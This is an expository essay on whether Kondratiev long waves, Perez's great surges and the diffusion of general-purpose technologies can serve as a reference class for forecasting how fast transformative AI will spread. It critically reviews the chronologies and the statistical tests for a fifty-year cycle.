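# Long-wave technology cycles as a guide to how fast transformative AI will spread

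## Long waves, general-purpose technologies and what a diffusion forecast needs

Forecasts of how long artificial intelligence (AI) will take to spread through the economy range from a few years to many decades. The history of past technologies might narrow that range, and long-wave theory is the most ambitious attempt to find a regular rhythm in it. A long wave, or Kondratiev wave, is a proposed cycle of about 40 to 60 years in prices, output or technology. Many long-wave theorists tie each cycle to a cluster of new technologies, from cotton machinery in the late eighteenth century, through railways, steel and the car, to the computer. If industrial economies followed such cycles, a forecaster who knew where AI stood in its cycle could estimate roughly how long the rest of its spread would take.

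Most academic economists do not accept long-wave theory. But a forecaster who rejects the fifty-year cycle can still learn from the historical record its supporters have collected of how long technologies such as railways and electric motors took to reach most of their users.

### Three versions of the long wave

The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev made the case for the cycle in the 1920s. A Dutch socialist, J. van Gelderen, had proposed something similar in 1913. According to *The Long Wave Debate 1*, the political scientist Goldstein's history of the early controversy, Kondratiev was the first to support the idea with substantial data. He used 25 series running from 1780 to 1925, including prices, wages, interest rates, bank deposits, foreign trade and industrial output. They covered England, France, the United States and Germany, and a couple covered the whole world.

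Hecht (2023), in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, reconstructed Kondratiev's method. Kondratiev fitted a smooth long-term trend to a series and kept the residuals, the part the trend left unexplained. He then replaced each year's residual with the average of the nine years centred on it. Ordinary business cycles last about seven to eleven years, so a nine-year average flattens most of them and leaves any slower movement visible. Kondratiev saw cycles of about fifty years in the smoothed curves. He published fitted trends for only 13 of the 25 series, all of them English or French, and 145 years of data cover fewer than three such cycles.

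Kondratiev at first wanted only to show that the waves existed. In 1928, under attack from Soviet critics, he offered an explanation based on investment, in which technology had little role. Railways, canals and factories cost a great deal and last for decades, and economies build them in bursts. A burst uses up savings until capital becomes expensive and investment drops. Capital becomes cheap again during the lean years, and eventually another burst begins. Kondratiev treated inventions as a result of the wave. He thought people made unusually many of them in the downswing, and industry applied them on a large scale only once the next upswing had started.

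The Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky agreed with Kondratiev that capitalism had long good periods and long bad ones, but denied that they formed a cycle. He thought they came from outside the economy, from wars, revolutions, newly opened territories and newly found resources. The dispute was partly about whether capitalism would survive, but it also matters for forecasting. Past periods can help predict when the next will begin if each phase produces the one after it, but not if each had its own separate cause, however regular they look on a chart.

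Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist at Harvard, named the waves after Kondratiev and argued in *Business Cycles* (1939) that innovation causes them. He used the word narrowly, to mean a change in how firms produce or sell things that no series of small steps could reach. His example, in *The Analysis of Economic Change* (1935), was that however many mail-coaches one adds, "you will never get a railroad by so doing".

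The 1935 article also describes how an innovation could drive a boom and then a slump. In the boom, entrepreneurs borrow to build railways. The lines take years to get into working order, and longer still to change where factories, farms and towns are, so for a while spending grows faster than output. Then the new services reach their markets and push out older firms, the railway companies repay their loans, credit contracts, and the economy goes through closures and readjustment. In the long-wave version, a new leading sector drives growth across the whole economy for decades until its returns diminish. Schumpeter saw three such eras: the industrial revolution, the age of steam and steel, and the age of electricity, chemistry and motors.

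The mathematics in the 1939 book was thin. Schumpeter added together three sine curves, with periods of roughly 3, 9 and 57 years, so that three short cycles fitted into each middle one and six middle ones into each long one. Hecht notes that he never measured how closely the sum matched any actual series. In his review of the book, *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, the economist Simon Kuznets (1940) made the same complaint. Kuznets also doubted the mechanism. He thought entrepreneurs would more likely move on to the next industry than sit idle while imitators copied one innovation, so innovations would arrive in a steady stream, with no bunching and no wave.

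In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, Carlota Perez (2009) tracks the spread of technologies, and presents this as a break with Kondratiev and Schumpeter, who had both tried to explain long swings in economic growth. Perez defines a technological revolution as a cluster of interdependent breakthroughs that can raise the efficiency of every other industry. A great surge is the spread of one such revolution through the economy, from first breakthrough to maturity. Perez counts five since the 1770s, the latest beginning with Intel's microprocessor in 1971.

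Each technological revolution has a cheap input with uses almost everywhere, such as coal, steel, oil or microchips. The revolution usually also brings new infrastructure, and over time managers and engineers settle on a new common sense about how to run a business. Firms learn it fairly quickly because slow learners lose business to competitors. Public institutions have typically been twenty to thirty years behind.

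A great surge has two halves, installation and deployment. During installation, investors pour money into the new technologies, build far ahead of demand and inflate a bubble. The bubble bursts and a recession follows. During deployment, the technologies reach broad use and the gains spread. How long the recession between them lasts depends on how soon governments create rules and institutions that suit the new technologies. So even in the version of the theory most concerned with technology, the timing depends partly on politics. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, acknowledges that the computing revolution has lasted much longer than the earlier ones did.

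The change of unit matters for anyone who wants to use the fifty-year figure to forecast diffusion. In Kondratiev's curves, fifty years is the time from one peak in prices or interest rates to the next, not the time a technology took to reach its users. A great surge is at least the right kind of interval for such a forecast, because it covers a technology's spread through the economy.

### Why most economists are unconvinced

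Goldstein, whose own research relies on long waves, reported that more than sixty years of study had produced no consensus on whether they exist, how far they extend or what causes them. Schools of thought formed around capital investment, innovation, crises of profitability and war, but each persuaded few people outside it. The well-known American economist Paul Samuelson reportedly dismissed long waves as "science fiction".

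The war explanation poses a particular problem for the others. Kondratiev's price series peak around the Napoleonic Wars, in the years after the American Civil War, and around the First World War. Prices jump in wartime because governments buy heavily while production suffers. Kuznets suspected that the waves existed only in prices and other monetary series, not in production. If that is right, the pattern reflects three big wars and has no bearing on the spread of technology.

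Some researchers still find the cycle. Hecht reanalysed Kondratiev's data with a newer technique that estimates the trend and several cycles at the same time, and again got a period of about fifty years. That is a reason to examine the statistics properly before rejecting the idea. But in 1940 Kuznets set a standard for long waves that required both evidence that the swings recur at about the same time across many parts of economic life and an explanation of why they recur. Hecht's result would satisfy only the first requirement. Forecasters need the explanation as much as historians do, because without a cause there is little reason to expect the next wave to resemble the last.

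### General-purpose technologies and transformative AI

Economists who reject long waves often still use the concept of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used in most sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Nuclear power is not one, despite its enormous effect on warfare, because it is used in only a few domains. Long-wave theorists add the claim that such technologies arrive in clusters or at regular intervals, which the definition does not require.

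Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a definition along these lines in 2016. Other writers have used the term for much smaller changes, such as the effect of current software on banking. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to resolve this ambiguity by distinguishing three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it has.

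- Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- At the middle level, which they call simply transformative AI, the change reaches most important aspects of life. Their precedents are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and the sign to look for is a rise in productivity across the whole economy.
- Radically transformative AI would shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done that.

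The industrial-revolution standard is the top level. Long waves mostly supply precedents for the middle level, and a forecaster can switch between the two without noticing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite Robert Ayres, who counted five technological transformations since 1770 and treated the first two together as the first industrial revolution, so by his count it spanned two waves. Someone who uses a single fifty-year wave as the precedent for transformative AI is forecasting a change on the scale of electricity. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution has only two precedents, the industrial revolution itself and the adoption of farming.

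The same paper gives a reason to expect AI to move faster than any of these. Electricity needed generators, cables and rewired factories, whereas AI runs on computers and networks that people already own. AI could therefore plausibly have an effect as large as electricity's in much less time, though the paper does not estimate how much less.

### Four dates in the life of a technology

How long electricity took depends on which dates you count from and to. People mix up four dates: invention, when somebody makes the technology work; first use, when somebody sells it or puts it to work; widespread use, when most of its eventual users have it; and, sometimes much later, a measurable effect on productivity, when output per hour rises in the statistics.

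Researchers measure three intervals between these dates, and their lengths can differ by decades for the same technology. An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country or sector. Diffusion time is how long the technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level of use. A productivity delay is the time from the technology's introduction to a measurable rise in output per hour.

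Schumpeter stressed the gap between invention and first commercial use, which Perez attributes to the fact that far more things are technically possible than are profitable or socially acceptable. The gap affects when a wave appears to begin. Bessemer steel was already replacing iron in the 1860s, in the middle of the railway age, but Perez dates the age of steel from the opening of Andrew Carnegie's Pittsburgh steelworks in 1875.

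The time from first use to widespread use also varies a good deal, even within one industry. Air conditioning took 24 years, from 1954, to reach 90% of the cars produced in the United States. Radial tyres, introduced in 1970, reached 90% of their market in under eight years. Perez gives the pair as an example of learning. By the time an industry is mature, its suppliers, engineers and customers already know what to do with a new product. The measured time also depends on how use is defined. The air-conditioning figure refers to new cars, and the share of all cars on the road with air conditioning would have risen more slowly, because people keep their old ones.

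Productivity is the hardest of the four to put a date on. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adjusted their definition of a general-purpose technology to allow for a common pattern in which large gains appear only after developers have made some of the early improvements and other people have come up with complementary inventions. A railway, for example, does little for output per hour until companies build freight depots and relocate factories. This is why chatbot use can spread very fast while productivity changes very slowly. Two forecasters who seem to disagree by thirty years about AI may be predicting the dates of different events.

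### Four requirements for a base rate

Suppose a builder says that a new kitchen will take six weeks, give or take a few days. The customer finds ten neighbours who have had similar kitchens fitted. The typical job took eleven weeks, and eight of the ten took between eight and sixteen. Those ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases that the customer treats as comparable. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that set, which here is eleven weeks. Calibration means adjusting a forecast so that both its central estimate and its range match what happened in comparable cases. The customer calibrates the builder's forecast by raising the estimate to eleven weeks and widening the range to between eight and sixteen.

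Long waves, or the technologies in them, could serve as a reference class for forecasting how fast AI will spread. This would require an event with a date, an interval that repeats, enough independent cases, and a reason to count AI among them.

A great surge runs from a breakthrough to maturity, and the average length of past surges means very little if people use different criteria to decide when each one ended. The breakthrough can be dated to a year, though historians can argue over which breakthrough to pick. Maturity is the point at which the possibilities for innovation begin to run out and markets fill up, and nobody can observe that in a particular year.

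The interval can vary from case to case, but it has to vary less than the forecasts it is meant to narrow. If the ten kitchens had taken anywhere from two weeks to two years, the customer would have learned almost nothing by asking. Forecasts for AI already range from a few years to many decades, so a record in which comparable technologies took anywhere from eight to eighty years would not narrow them.

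Even if everything else about long waves is right, the number of cases limits what they can contribute to a forecast. If *n* past intervals and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the *n* + 1 intervals is equally likely to be the shortest, and equally likely to be the longest. The next interval therefore has a 2/(*n* + 1) chance of falling outside the range of the past ones and an (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) chance of falling inside it. Five technological revolutions give four intervals from one start to the next, so a forecaster who used the whole range from shortest to longest would be right three times in five. Raising that to nine times in ten would take 19 intervals, or 950 years of industrial history at fifty years each.

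Studying individual technologies is the natural way around this problem, because there are far more of them than there are waves. But they are not fully independent, since some depend on others or spread under the same conditions. Electrical equipment and long-distance cables depended on cheap steel, and radios and vacuum cleaners spread through homes that already had electricity for lighting. A data set of a hundred inventions may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases would.

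The last requirement is a reason to put AI in the class at all. Perez holds that AI is a major development within the computing revolution that began in 1971, not a new technological revolution, much as plastics arrived partway through the age of mass production and electricity partway through the age of steel. Many economists instead treat AI as the next general-purpose technology. The two views lead to very different forecasts. If AI opens a new surge, installation has barely started and broad deployment could be decades away. If AI belongs to the old surge, its closest precedents are materials such as nylon and synthetic rubber, which spread through an economy that mass production had already reorganised.

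## How long-wave theorists date the waves

Perez dates the start of the computing revolution to 1971, but other long-wave theorists date the start of the latest wave to other years. Most of them date waves by their turning points. A peak is the year an upswing gives way to a downswing, and a trough is the year the next upswing begins.

The chronologies rest on different kinds of evidence. Kondratiev and the American economic historian Walt Rostow looked mainly at prices. The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel used industrial output and trade, and the Dutch economist J. J. van Duijn used world industrial output. Goldstein, in *The Long Wave Debate 3*, part of a study published in 1988, lists the dates of all four, along with Schumpeter's. For the most recent wave, Akaev and Korotayev (2016), in *Global Economic Dynamics of the Forthcoming Years. A Forecast*, use dates that Akaev had proposed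 earlier and support them with figures on growth, investment and productivity. Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, instead gives the year in which each technological revolution began.

In the table, a slash marks a range of years. Each cell gives a trough and the following peak, except that Schumpeter gave only troughs and Perez's years are starting dates.

| Scholar | Evidence | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | Fourth wave | Fifth wave |
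|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kondratiev | Mainly prices | 1787/93 to 1810/17 | 1844/51 to 1870/75 | 1890/96 to 1914/20 | – | – |
| Schumpeter | General economic activity | 1787 | 1842 | 1897 | – | – |
| Mandel | British industrial output | peak 1827 | 1848 to 1876 | 1894 to 1914 | 1939 to 1968 | – |
| Rostow | Prices | 1790 to 1815 | 1848 to 1873 | 1896 to 1920 | 1935 to 1951 | trough 1972 |
| Van Duijn | World industrial output | unconvinced it existed | 1845 to 1872 | 1892 to 1929 | 1948 to 1973 | – |
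| Akaev and Korotayev | Growth, investment, productivity | – | – | – | – | 1982 to 2006 |
| Perez | Key innovations | 1771 | 1829 | 1875 | 1908 | 1971 |

### Close agreement up to about 1920

Except for Perez's, the rows nearly match until about 1920. Goldstein compared the schemes of 33 scholars and found a strong consensus on dates, though the scholars disagreed about what caused the waves. He compared the schemes against a chronology of ten waves since 1495, which he had combined from four earlier ones. He took the dates up to 1650 from the French historian Fernand Braudel, those from 1650 to 1790 from the economist Andre Gunder Frank, those from 1790 to 1917 from Kondratiev, and the rest from Mandel.

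The scholars agree most closely on the trough of the 1890s, which every scheme on Goldstein's list puts between 1890 and 1898. They put the peak before it between 1870 and 1876, except in American price series, which peaked in the mid-1860s, around the end of the Civil War. They agree less on the first peak, with dates from 1808 to 1827, and on the peak around the First World War, with dates from 1913 to 1929.

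Prices moved in long swings between 1800 and 1940. Goldstein reproduces another researcher's averages for the United States, where prices rose by 1.7% a year from 1800 to 1814 and fell by 1.9% a year from 1815 to 1843. They rose again until 1864, fell until 1896, rose by 5.8% a year until 1920 and then fell until 1940.

### Why the agreement is weaker than it looks

The agreement among the 33 chronologies is weaker evidence than it would be if the scholars had worked from separate data without seeing each other's answers. Most of them studied prices, and often the same prices, because price records are by far the most plentiful long-run economic data and almost the only data for the years before about 1790. Gaston Imbert, who in the 1950s dated waves in several countries, relied on an existing index for England and on a single earlier author for both Belgium and Italy.

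Scholars also borrowed dates from one another. Kuznets worked out a full set of peaks and troughs from Schumpeter's outline, with Schumpeter's advice and consent, and both schemes appear on Goldstein's list. Imbert's English dates fit the yardstick very well up to 1650, but Goldstein concedes in a footnote that this is to be expected, because that part of the yardstick comes from Braudel, who used Imbert as a main source. From 1790 to 1917 the yardstick is Kondratiev's own chronology, and most of the other scholars wrote after he published it. In *Knowledge Cumulation in the Long Cycle Field*, another chapter of the same study, Goldstein calls Kondratiev's work an exemplar for all the long-wave schools, meaning a model that later researchers copied.

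Goldstein was also generous about what counted as a match. He paired a 1778 peak in one chronology of American wholesale prices, listed there with a question mark, with a yardstick peak 16 years earlier, in 1762. If peaks come fifty years apart, a year picked at random will be 12.5 years from the nearest one on average, so this match was worse than the average random guess. He also set aside one or two "stray" schemes that did not fit, including one for wheat prices in Cologne. Most of the matches are far closer than the 1778 one, but the count of 33 includes some that add no evidence of agreement.

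To date waves in output, Mandel and several researchers who followed his method chose turning points separately for each series, at its own high and low points. One of these researchers began an upswing in 1865, seventeen years after the yardstick's date. Growth from a low point to a high point will nearly always be faster than growth from there to the next low point, whether or not the economy has a cycle. Goldstein thought the resulting bias was small in Mandel's case, because Mandel's dates for different countries were close together, but he still called the approach weak.

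Kondratiev's own dates are less certain than the later literature suggests. He identified the waves from smoothed curves but took the published turning points from the highest and lowest values in the raw data. When Hecht recalculated the dates from the smoothed figures, the first peak in English prices moved from 1814 to 1803, and the next trough moved from 1849 to 1830. Hecht's newer technique put them at 1809 and 1839. The turning points after 1870 hardly moved in the smoothed figures, so the uncertainty is mostly about the first wave and the start of the second. Kondratiev also dated the first trough in American prices to 1790, although his American data began in 1791.

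Day recounts in *The Theory of Long Waves* that Kondratiev first brought up long cycles as a tentative generalisation, in the last chapter of a 1922 book. Kondratiev later described his turning points as only the most probable ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Kondratieff, N. D*, the economist George Garvy re-examined the evidence in 1943 and concluded that many of the dates were arbitrary.

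Still, some of the agreement on dates comes from people with no stake in the theory. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, leading American experts on ordinary business cycles, doubted that Kondratiev's waves reflected economic growth. Yet their dates for American prices are close to everyone else's, with peaks in 1814, 1864 and 1920 and troughs in 1789, 1843 and 1896. In *A War-Economy Theory*, Goldstein judges that most of the evidence points to wars as the cause of these turns.

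### Where the dates part

The chronologies begin to diverge in the 1920s. Rostow has a downswing beginning in 1920, while van Duijn, looking at factories, has the upswing continuing to 1929. Rostow puts the next trough in 1935 and van Duijn puts it in 1948. Mandel's date falls between the two.

Rostow and Van Duijn place opposite events in the early 1970s. Rostow has a trough in 1972, with an upswing about to begin. Van Duijn has a peak in 1973, and the contents page of Van Duijn's book lists the stagnation of the 1970s under the "fourth Kondratieff downswing". Both scholars accept long waves, and their dates for the 1870s agree to within a few years, but a reader in 1973 would have got contradictory answers from them about whether the next quarter-century would be good or bad.

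The theorists' dates conflict because some dated prices and others dated production. In the slumps of the nineteenth century and the 1930s, falling prices and stagnant production usually went together, so it made little difference which one a scholar dated. After the Second World War, they no longer did. Rostow's price downswing of 1951 to 1972 falls almost entirely inside van Duijn's upswing of 1948 to 1973, when industrial output grew by 4.7% a year in the United States and 9.1% in West Germany. Then in the 1970s prices soared while production stagnated. Goldstein began with Mandel's date of 1968 for the latest peak, but moved it to 1980 after concluding that prices and production do not turn at the same time.

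Theorists disagree about when the fifth wave started for a similar reason. Akaev and Korotayev begin it in 1982 because world growth revived that year and stayed at 3% to 4% a year until 1994. They end the upswing in 2006, when growth and investment in the rich countries were about to fall. Perez begins the wave in 1971, with the microprocessor. Both dates can be right because they mark different events. But adding fifty years to the start of the wave gives 2021 with Perez's date and 2032 with Akaev and Korotayev's.

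### Two meanings of a fifty-year wave

Perez used to work with waves of growth but gave them up, largely because of the 1920s. Schumpeter's dating put that decade in the downswing of the third wave. In the United States, though, it was a time of fast growth and financial boom, and most of the technologies behind the prosperity after 1945 were developing and starting to spread. Perez therefore tracked technologies instead of output. Her surges include prosperity both before and after a crash, so they don't match a single rise and fall in growth.

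Each surge starts with what Perez calls a "big bang", an innovation impressive enough to show entrepreneurs that a new field of profit has opened. Richard Arkwright's cotton mill began the first in 1771, and the *Rocket* locomotive, built for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, began the second in 1829. Carnegie's steelworks followed in 1875, Ford's Model T in 1908 and the microprocessor in 1971. Perez calls the dating "inevitably fuzzy". Historians choose these events already knowing which industries became important, and no statistical series can show that the choice was wrong.

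A "fifty-year wave" can therefore mean fifty years between peaks in prices, or fifty years between the introduction of two sets of technologies. A forecaster could convert one kind of date into the other if the interval between a new set of technologies and the next price trough were constant. It was roughly constant for only the first three sets. Arkwright's mill, the *Rocket* and Carnegie's steelworks each came between 15 and 22 years before the next of Kondratiev's troughs, which fits the idea that new technologies appear in bad times and lift the economy in the following upswing. The pattern broke down with the Model T, which came 27 years before Rostow's next trough and 40 before van Duijn's. The microprocessor came 11 years before the recovery from which Akaev dates the fifth wave.

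Neither meaning gives the time a technology takes to spread. Perez's surges overlap, so the gap between two starting dates doesn't show how long the earlier surge lasted. The age of steel began 33 years before the Model T opened the next surge, but it was still in its deployment phase more than a decade after that, so it lasted at least 43 years. According to Perez, the economists Chris Freeman and Francisco Louçã hold that the full diffusion of a technological revolution may take more than a century, counting from its first practical or scientific roots to the survival of some parts of it after maturity.

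### What four intervals can predict

A forecaster who accepts Perez's dates could estimate when the next technological revolution will start from the intervals between the starts of past ones, which are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. Their mean is 50 years and their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the mean, is about 13.4 years.

A common shortcut would be to go about two standard deviations either side of the mean, which gives a range of 24 to 76 years. That treats the mean and the standard deviation as known, when both are estimates from four numbers. The proper 95% prediction interval allows for this by using Student's *t* distribution, whose multiplier for four observations is 3.18 instead of 1.96, and by adding a term for the uncertainty in the mean:

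50 ± 3.18 × 13.4 × √(1 + 1/4) = 50 ± 48

The next interval should therefore last roughly 2 to 98 years. Counting from 1971, the sixth revolution would begin between 1973 and 2069.

Some of that range has already passed. If no sixth revolution had begun by 2026, the interval must be longer than 55 years, and the same assumptions then give a 50% chance that one begins by about 2036 and a 95% chance that one begins by about 2074. The calculation cannot show whether AI is itself the start of the sixth revolution, which is a separate dispute.

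The calculation assumes that the four intervals and the next one are independent draws from the same normal distribution, and that the dates are correct. A normal distribution cannot be exactly right, because it gives a small probability to negative intervals. Independence is also doubtful, because dating one revolution too early makes the interval before it too short and the interval after it too long. Perez's shortest interval does come immediately before the longest.

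In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez dates the start of the mass-production revolution to 1913, with Ford's assembly line, rather than 1908, with the Model T. Moving the date by five years changes the intervals between revolutions to 58, 46, 38 and 58 years and narrows the prediction to between 15 and 85 years. The mean interval stays at 50 years because it depends only on the first and last dates, which are four intervals and 200 years apart.

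Price waves offer more cases. Goldstein's dates give nine intervals between price peaks from 1529 to 1968, ranging from 30 to 70 years. The same formula gives a range of about 19 to 78 years for the next interval. This range is narrower, but it is a prediction about prices, and more than half of the intervals begin before the industrial revolution. The date of one peak is also uncertain. Braudel gave no date for it, so Goldstein chose 1559, from a cycle that Imbert had found in England and Spain but not in France, Germany or Italy.

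### The reply that waves are phases

Long-wave theorists respond to calculations like these by saying that they never promised a fixed period. Goldstein, in *Defining Long Cycles*, quotes Kondratiev as saying that in economic life "there is nothing like strict periodicity". Kondratiev meant by regularity that the waves keep recurring, at about the same time in different countries and data series. Trotsky compared the movement to a heartbeat, and the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein compared it to breathing, which is a cycle even though breaths vary in length. Goldstein accordingly measures history in phases instead of years, and asks whether upswings and downswings alternate. Perez likewise finds the regularity in the type of process, not in its dates or durations.

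Uneven intervals do not disprove the theory. Breathing, for example, is a real cycle even though breaths are unevenly spaced. But people have observed enormous numbers of breaths and understand how the lungs work, whereas long-wave theorists have at most ten waves, all from one connected history, and no agreed mechanism. Goldstein accepts that the number of cases is "in a real sense" one, so he uses statistics mainly to describe the past rather than to draw inferences from a sample.

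Alternating phases do not need a cycle behind them, either. The economic historian Angus Maddison also divided the period since 1820 into phases of faster and slower growth, five of them, but put the changes down to particular shocks, accidents and policies. He thought a regular long-term rhythm unproven. (Whether statistical tests can find one is a separate question from how to date it.)

The reply also leaves a forecaster of diffusion without a number of years. It offers only an order of events, which in Perez's version is a build-out, a crash and then broad use. To use that order, a forecaster has to know which phase the economy is in now, and the dating methods are slow to reveal it. A period counts as an upswing only if growth was faster than in the periods before and after it. Akaev and Korotayev expected a sixth upswing to begin in 2018, and gave its end as 2050 in their abstract and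 2040 in the text. Even if it ended in 2040, nobody could confirm the upswing by this method until the next downswing was well under way.

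## Statistical tests for a fifty-year cycle in prices and output

A statistical test for a fifty-year cycle estimates how often a series with no cycle would produce swings as long and regular as those in the record. A chronology alone cannot show that a cycle exists, because a series without one can also be divided into rises and falls. The test's result depends heavily on how the researcher processes the data before looking for swings.

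### The trends Kondratiev fitted

Industrial output grew so much during the nineteenth century that the growth hides any slow swing around it, which is why Kondratiev subtracted a trend from each series before taking nine-year averages of the residuals. The trend was a simple equation. He used a straight line for French government bonds, parabolas for English coal, iron and lead, and a cubic, which can bend twice, for English wholesale prices. In Hecht's recalculation the price trend is

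138.94 − 1.113*t* − 0.00258*t*² + 0.00019*t*³

where *t* measures time in years.

Hecht repeated the regressions with modern software and got nearly the same coefficients, several of them identical, so Kondratiev's staff did the arithmetic well. But the same steps can produce an apparent cycle in a series that has none.

### How a trend can create a cycle

An economy that grows by 1% a year for fifty years and by 2% a year for the next fifty has one change in its growth rate and no cycle. A researcher takes the logarithm of its output, which turns steady growth into a straight line, and fits either a straight line or a parabola to all hundred years by least squares. The table shows the distance between actual output and the fitted trend.

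| Trend | Year 0 | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 75 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | +13% | 0% | −12% | 0% | +13% |
| Parabola | −3% | +2% | −5% | +2% | −3% |

With the straight line, output seems to follow a single century-long wave. With the parabola, it has troughs in years 0, 50 and 100 and peaks in years 23 and 77, so the peaks are 53 years apart. A nine-year average would soften the sharp trough in year 50 and leave the rest of the wave unchanged.

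Kondratiev admitted that his trends might not match the economy's real long-run development, and Garvy complained in 1943 that Kondratiev had never made clear what they stood for. In *Long Waves*, a review of the field, Silverberg (2003) concludes more generally that without a good argument for one form of trend over another, a researcher can produce almost any long cycle.

### How averaging can create a cycle

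Another problem is that a moving average of random numbers can rise and fall in regular-looking waves. Eugen Slutsky, a statistician who worked under Kondratiev at a Moscow research institute, proved this in 1927.

Suppose somebody rolls a die once a year and replaces each roll with the average of the nine rolls centred on it. The rolls are independent, but neighbouring averages share eight of their nine rolls, so the average can move by at most five-ninths of a point in a year, and the correlation between one year's average and the next is 8/9. The averages form a smooth line that drifts above and below 3.5, crossing it on the way up about once every 13 years (the formula for normally distributed numbers, 2π/arccos(8/9), gives 13.2). Someone who saw only the averages could easily mistake them for a business cycle.

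Slutsky's effect alone does not explain Kondratiev's waves, because thirteen years is much shorter than fifty. Averaging repeatedly, or over more years, produces longer waves. More importantly, unlike a dice roll, each year's price level or output starts from where the last one ended. Shocks therefore accumulate, and the level can stay high or low for decades without an underlying cycle.

Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, argues that in many economic and political series, slower movements are larger than faster ones at every time scale. In such a series, the strongest wave an analyst finds will have a period about half the length of the record. Economists with 100 to 150 years of statistics kept finding cycles of 50 to 60 years.

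Goldstein's chronology of price waves seems to count against this explanation, since it covers more than four centuries and its peaks are still about fifty years apart. However, he pieced it together from older chronologies, using no more than about 155 years from any of them.

### Spectral analysis and short records

Spectral analysis, the standard tool for finding cycles, splits a series into sine waves of different periods and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. A true fifty-year cycle would appear as a peak at fifty years on the resulting graph, called a spectrum. The method works well on sound or tides, where the record contains thousands of cycles.

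Spectral analysis assumes that a series keeps the same average and variability throughout. Output does not, and its growth trend appears in the spectrum as a very slow wave that researchers cannot separate from a fifty-year one. They have to remove the trend first, which brings back the problem of choosing which trend to fit. Many now analyse yearly growth rates instead, which avoids fitting a curve but makes slow waves harder to see. A fifty-year wave in the level of output shrinks to about an eighth of its height in the growth rates, while a two-year wave doubles.

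Short records also make it hard to measure a long cycle's period. A 137-year record provides independent readings only for sine waves that fit into it a whole number of times, which have periods of 137, 68.5, 45.7, 34.3 years and so on. None of these periods falls between 46 and 68 years. An analyst can calculate a more exact period in that gap only by assuming that the cycle is a regular sine wave, which is part of what the test is supposed to establish.

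A spectrum will have some peaks even if the data contain no cycle. The spectra of economic series typically slope smoothly down from slow movements to fast ones, with random bumps. Silverberg would take a peak seriously only if it was at least ten times higher than its surroundings and remained when the trend was removed in different ways.

The economist van Ewijk thought this kind of analysis needed a minimum of about three full cycles. According to Hecht, van Ewijk applied it in 1982 to prices and production in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. He found a long wave up to 1930, mostly in prices, but could not confirm it in data running to 1977. This fits Kuznets's suspicion that the waves occurred in prices and not in production.

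### World output since 1870

Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found a cycle of 52 to 53 years in the annual growth of world GDP (gross domestic product, the total value of output) from 1871 to 2007. They calculated that a series with no such cycle would produce a result this strong only 4% to 5% of the time, which just passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The data cover about 2.6 cycles, fewer than van Ewijk's minimum.

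The result did not come from the original figures. In those, the 52-year wave accounted for only about 5% of the variation in growth, and a wave of 13 to 15 years stood out more clearly. Korotayev and Tsirel attributed the shorter wave to the gaps between the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War.

To judge the peaks, they needed to know what the spectrum of an economy without cycles would look like. They assumed that some shocks last a single year and others fade gradually, which gives the curve

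*f*(ω) = *a* + *b*α/(α² + ω²)

Here ω is the frequency, *a* is the contribution of the one-year shocks, *b* sets the size of the lasting ones, and α is the speed at which those fade. They divided the actual spectrum by this curve. In the original series, the ratio at 52 years was close to one, and chance alone would produce a higher ratio more than a third of the time. Replacing growth in 1914–1919 and 1939–1946 with each period's average made little difference.

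Korotayev and Tsirel then replaced the growth rates for 1914 to 1946, 33 of the 137 years, with either the average for those years (1.5%) or the average for the whole period (3.2%). The probability of getting the 52-year peak by chance fell to 6% or 7%, still too high for them to be confident. They also found a peak at a little over 17 years, almost exactly a third of 52, and treated it as an overtone of the long wave. Testing the two peaks together lowered the probability to 4% to 5%.

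There is a reasonable case for removing the war years, because growth swung so violently in them that it could hide a slow wave. But Kondratiev held that the long wave helped to cause wars, and if he was right, removing those years also removes part of the cycle. Testing several versions of a series also gives several chances to get a probability below 5%, and the reported probability isn't adjusted for this. Under the test's assumptions, a probability of 6% or 7% corresponds to a peak about 2.7 times the expected height, well short of the factor of ten that Silverberg asks for.

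Other favourable results have not lasted. Korotayev and Tsirel note that Rainer Metz found long waves in European and world production with spectral analysis in 1992 and later withdrew the findings. (By Hecht's account, Metz went on to identify long waves in British pig iron and in British GDP per head in 2011.)

### Models that include a cycle from the start

An unobserved-components model treats a series as the sum of parts that nobody can measure directly, and estimates all of them at once. Hecht's version has a trend, three cycles (long, medium and short) and random noise. The trend can follow a fixed curve or drift from year to year. The model improves on Kondratiev's procedure, in which an error in the trend passes straight into the residuals.

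Hecht applied the model to 16 of Kondratiev's series. The long cycle averaged 49.3 years and ranged from 39 years for English cast iron to 61 for French wholesale prices. The model also estimates a damping factor, the share of its height that a cycle would keep from one year to the next if no new shocks arrived. The average was 0.996, so a cycle would still have about four-fifths of its height after fifty years. Hecht takes this as evidence that the economy generates the waves itself, contrary to Trotsky's view that they came from outside.

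But some of these series are too short to support that conclusion. The French price data run from 1858 to 1925, barely longer than the 61-year cycle the model found in them. Over so short a span, one turn of a lasting cycle would look the same as the effect of one long disturbance. For English coal output, the model estimated a period of 54 years from 63 years of data, yet the turning points in the same model's long cycle were on average only 40 years apart.

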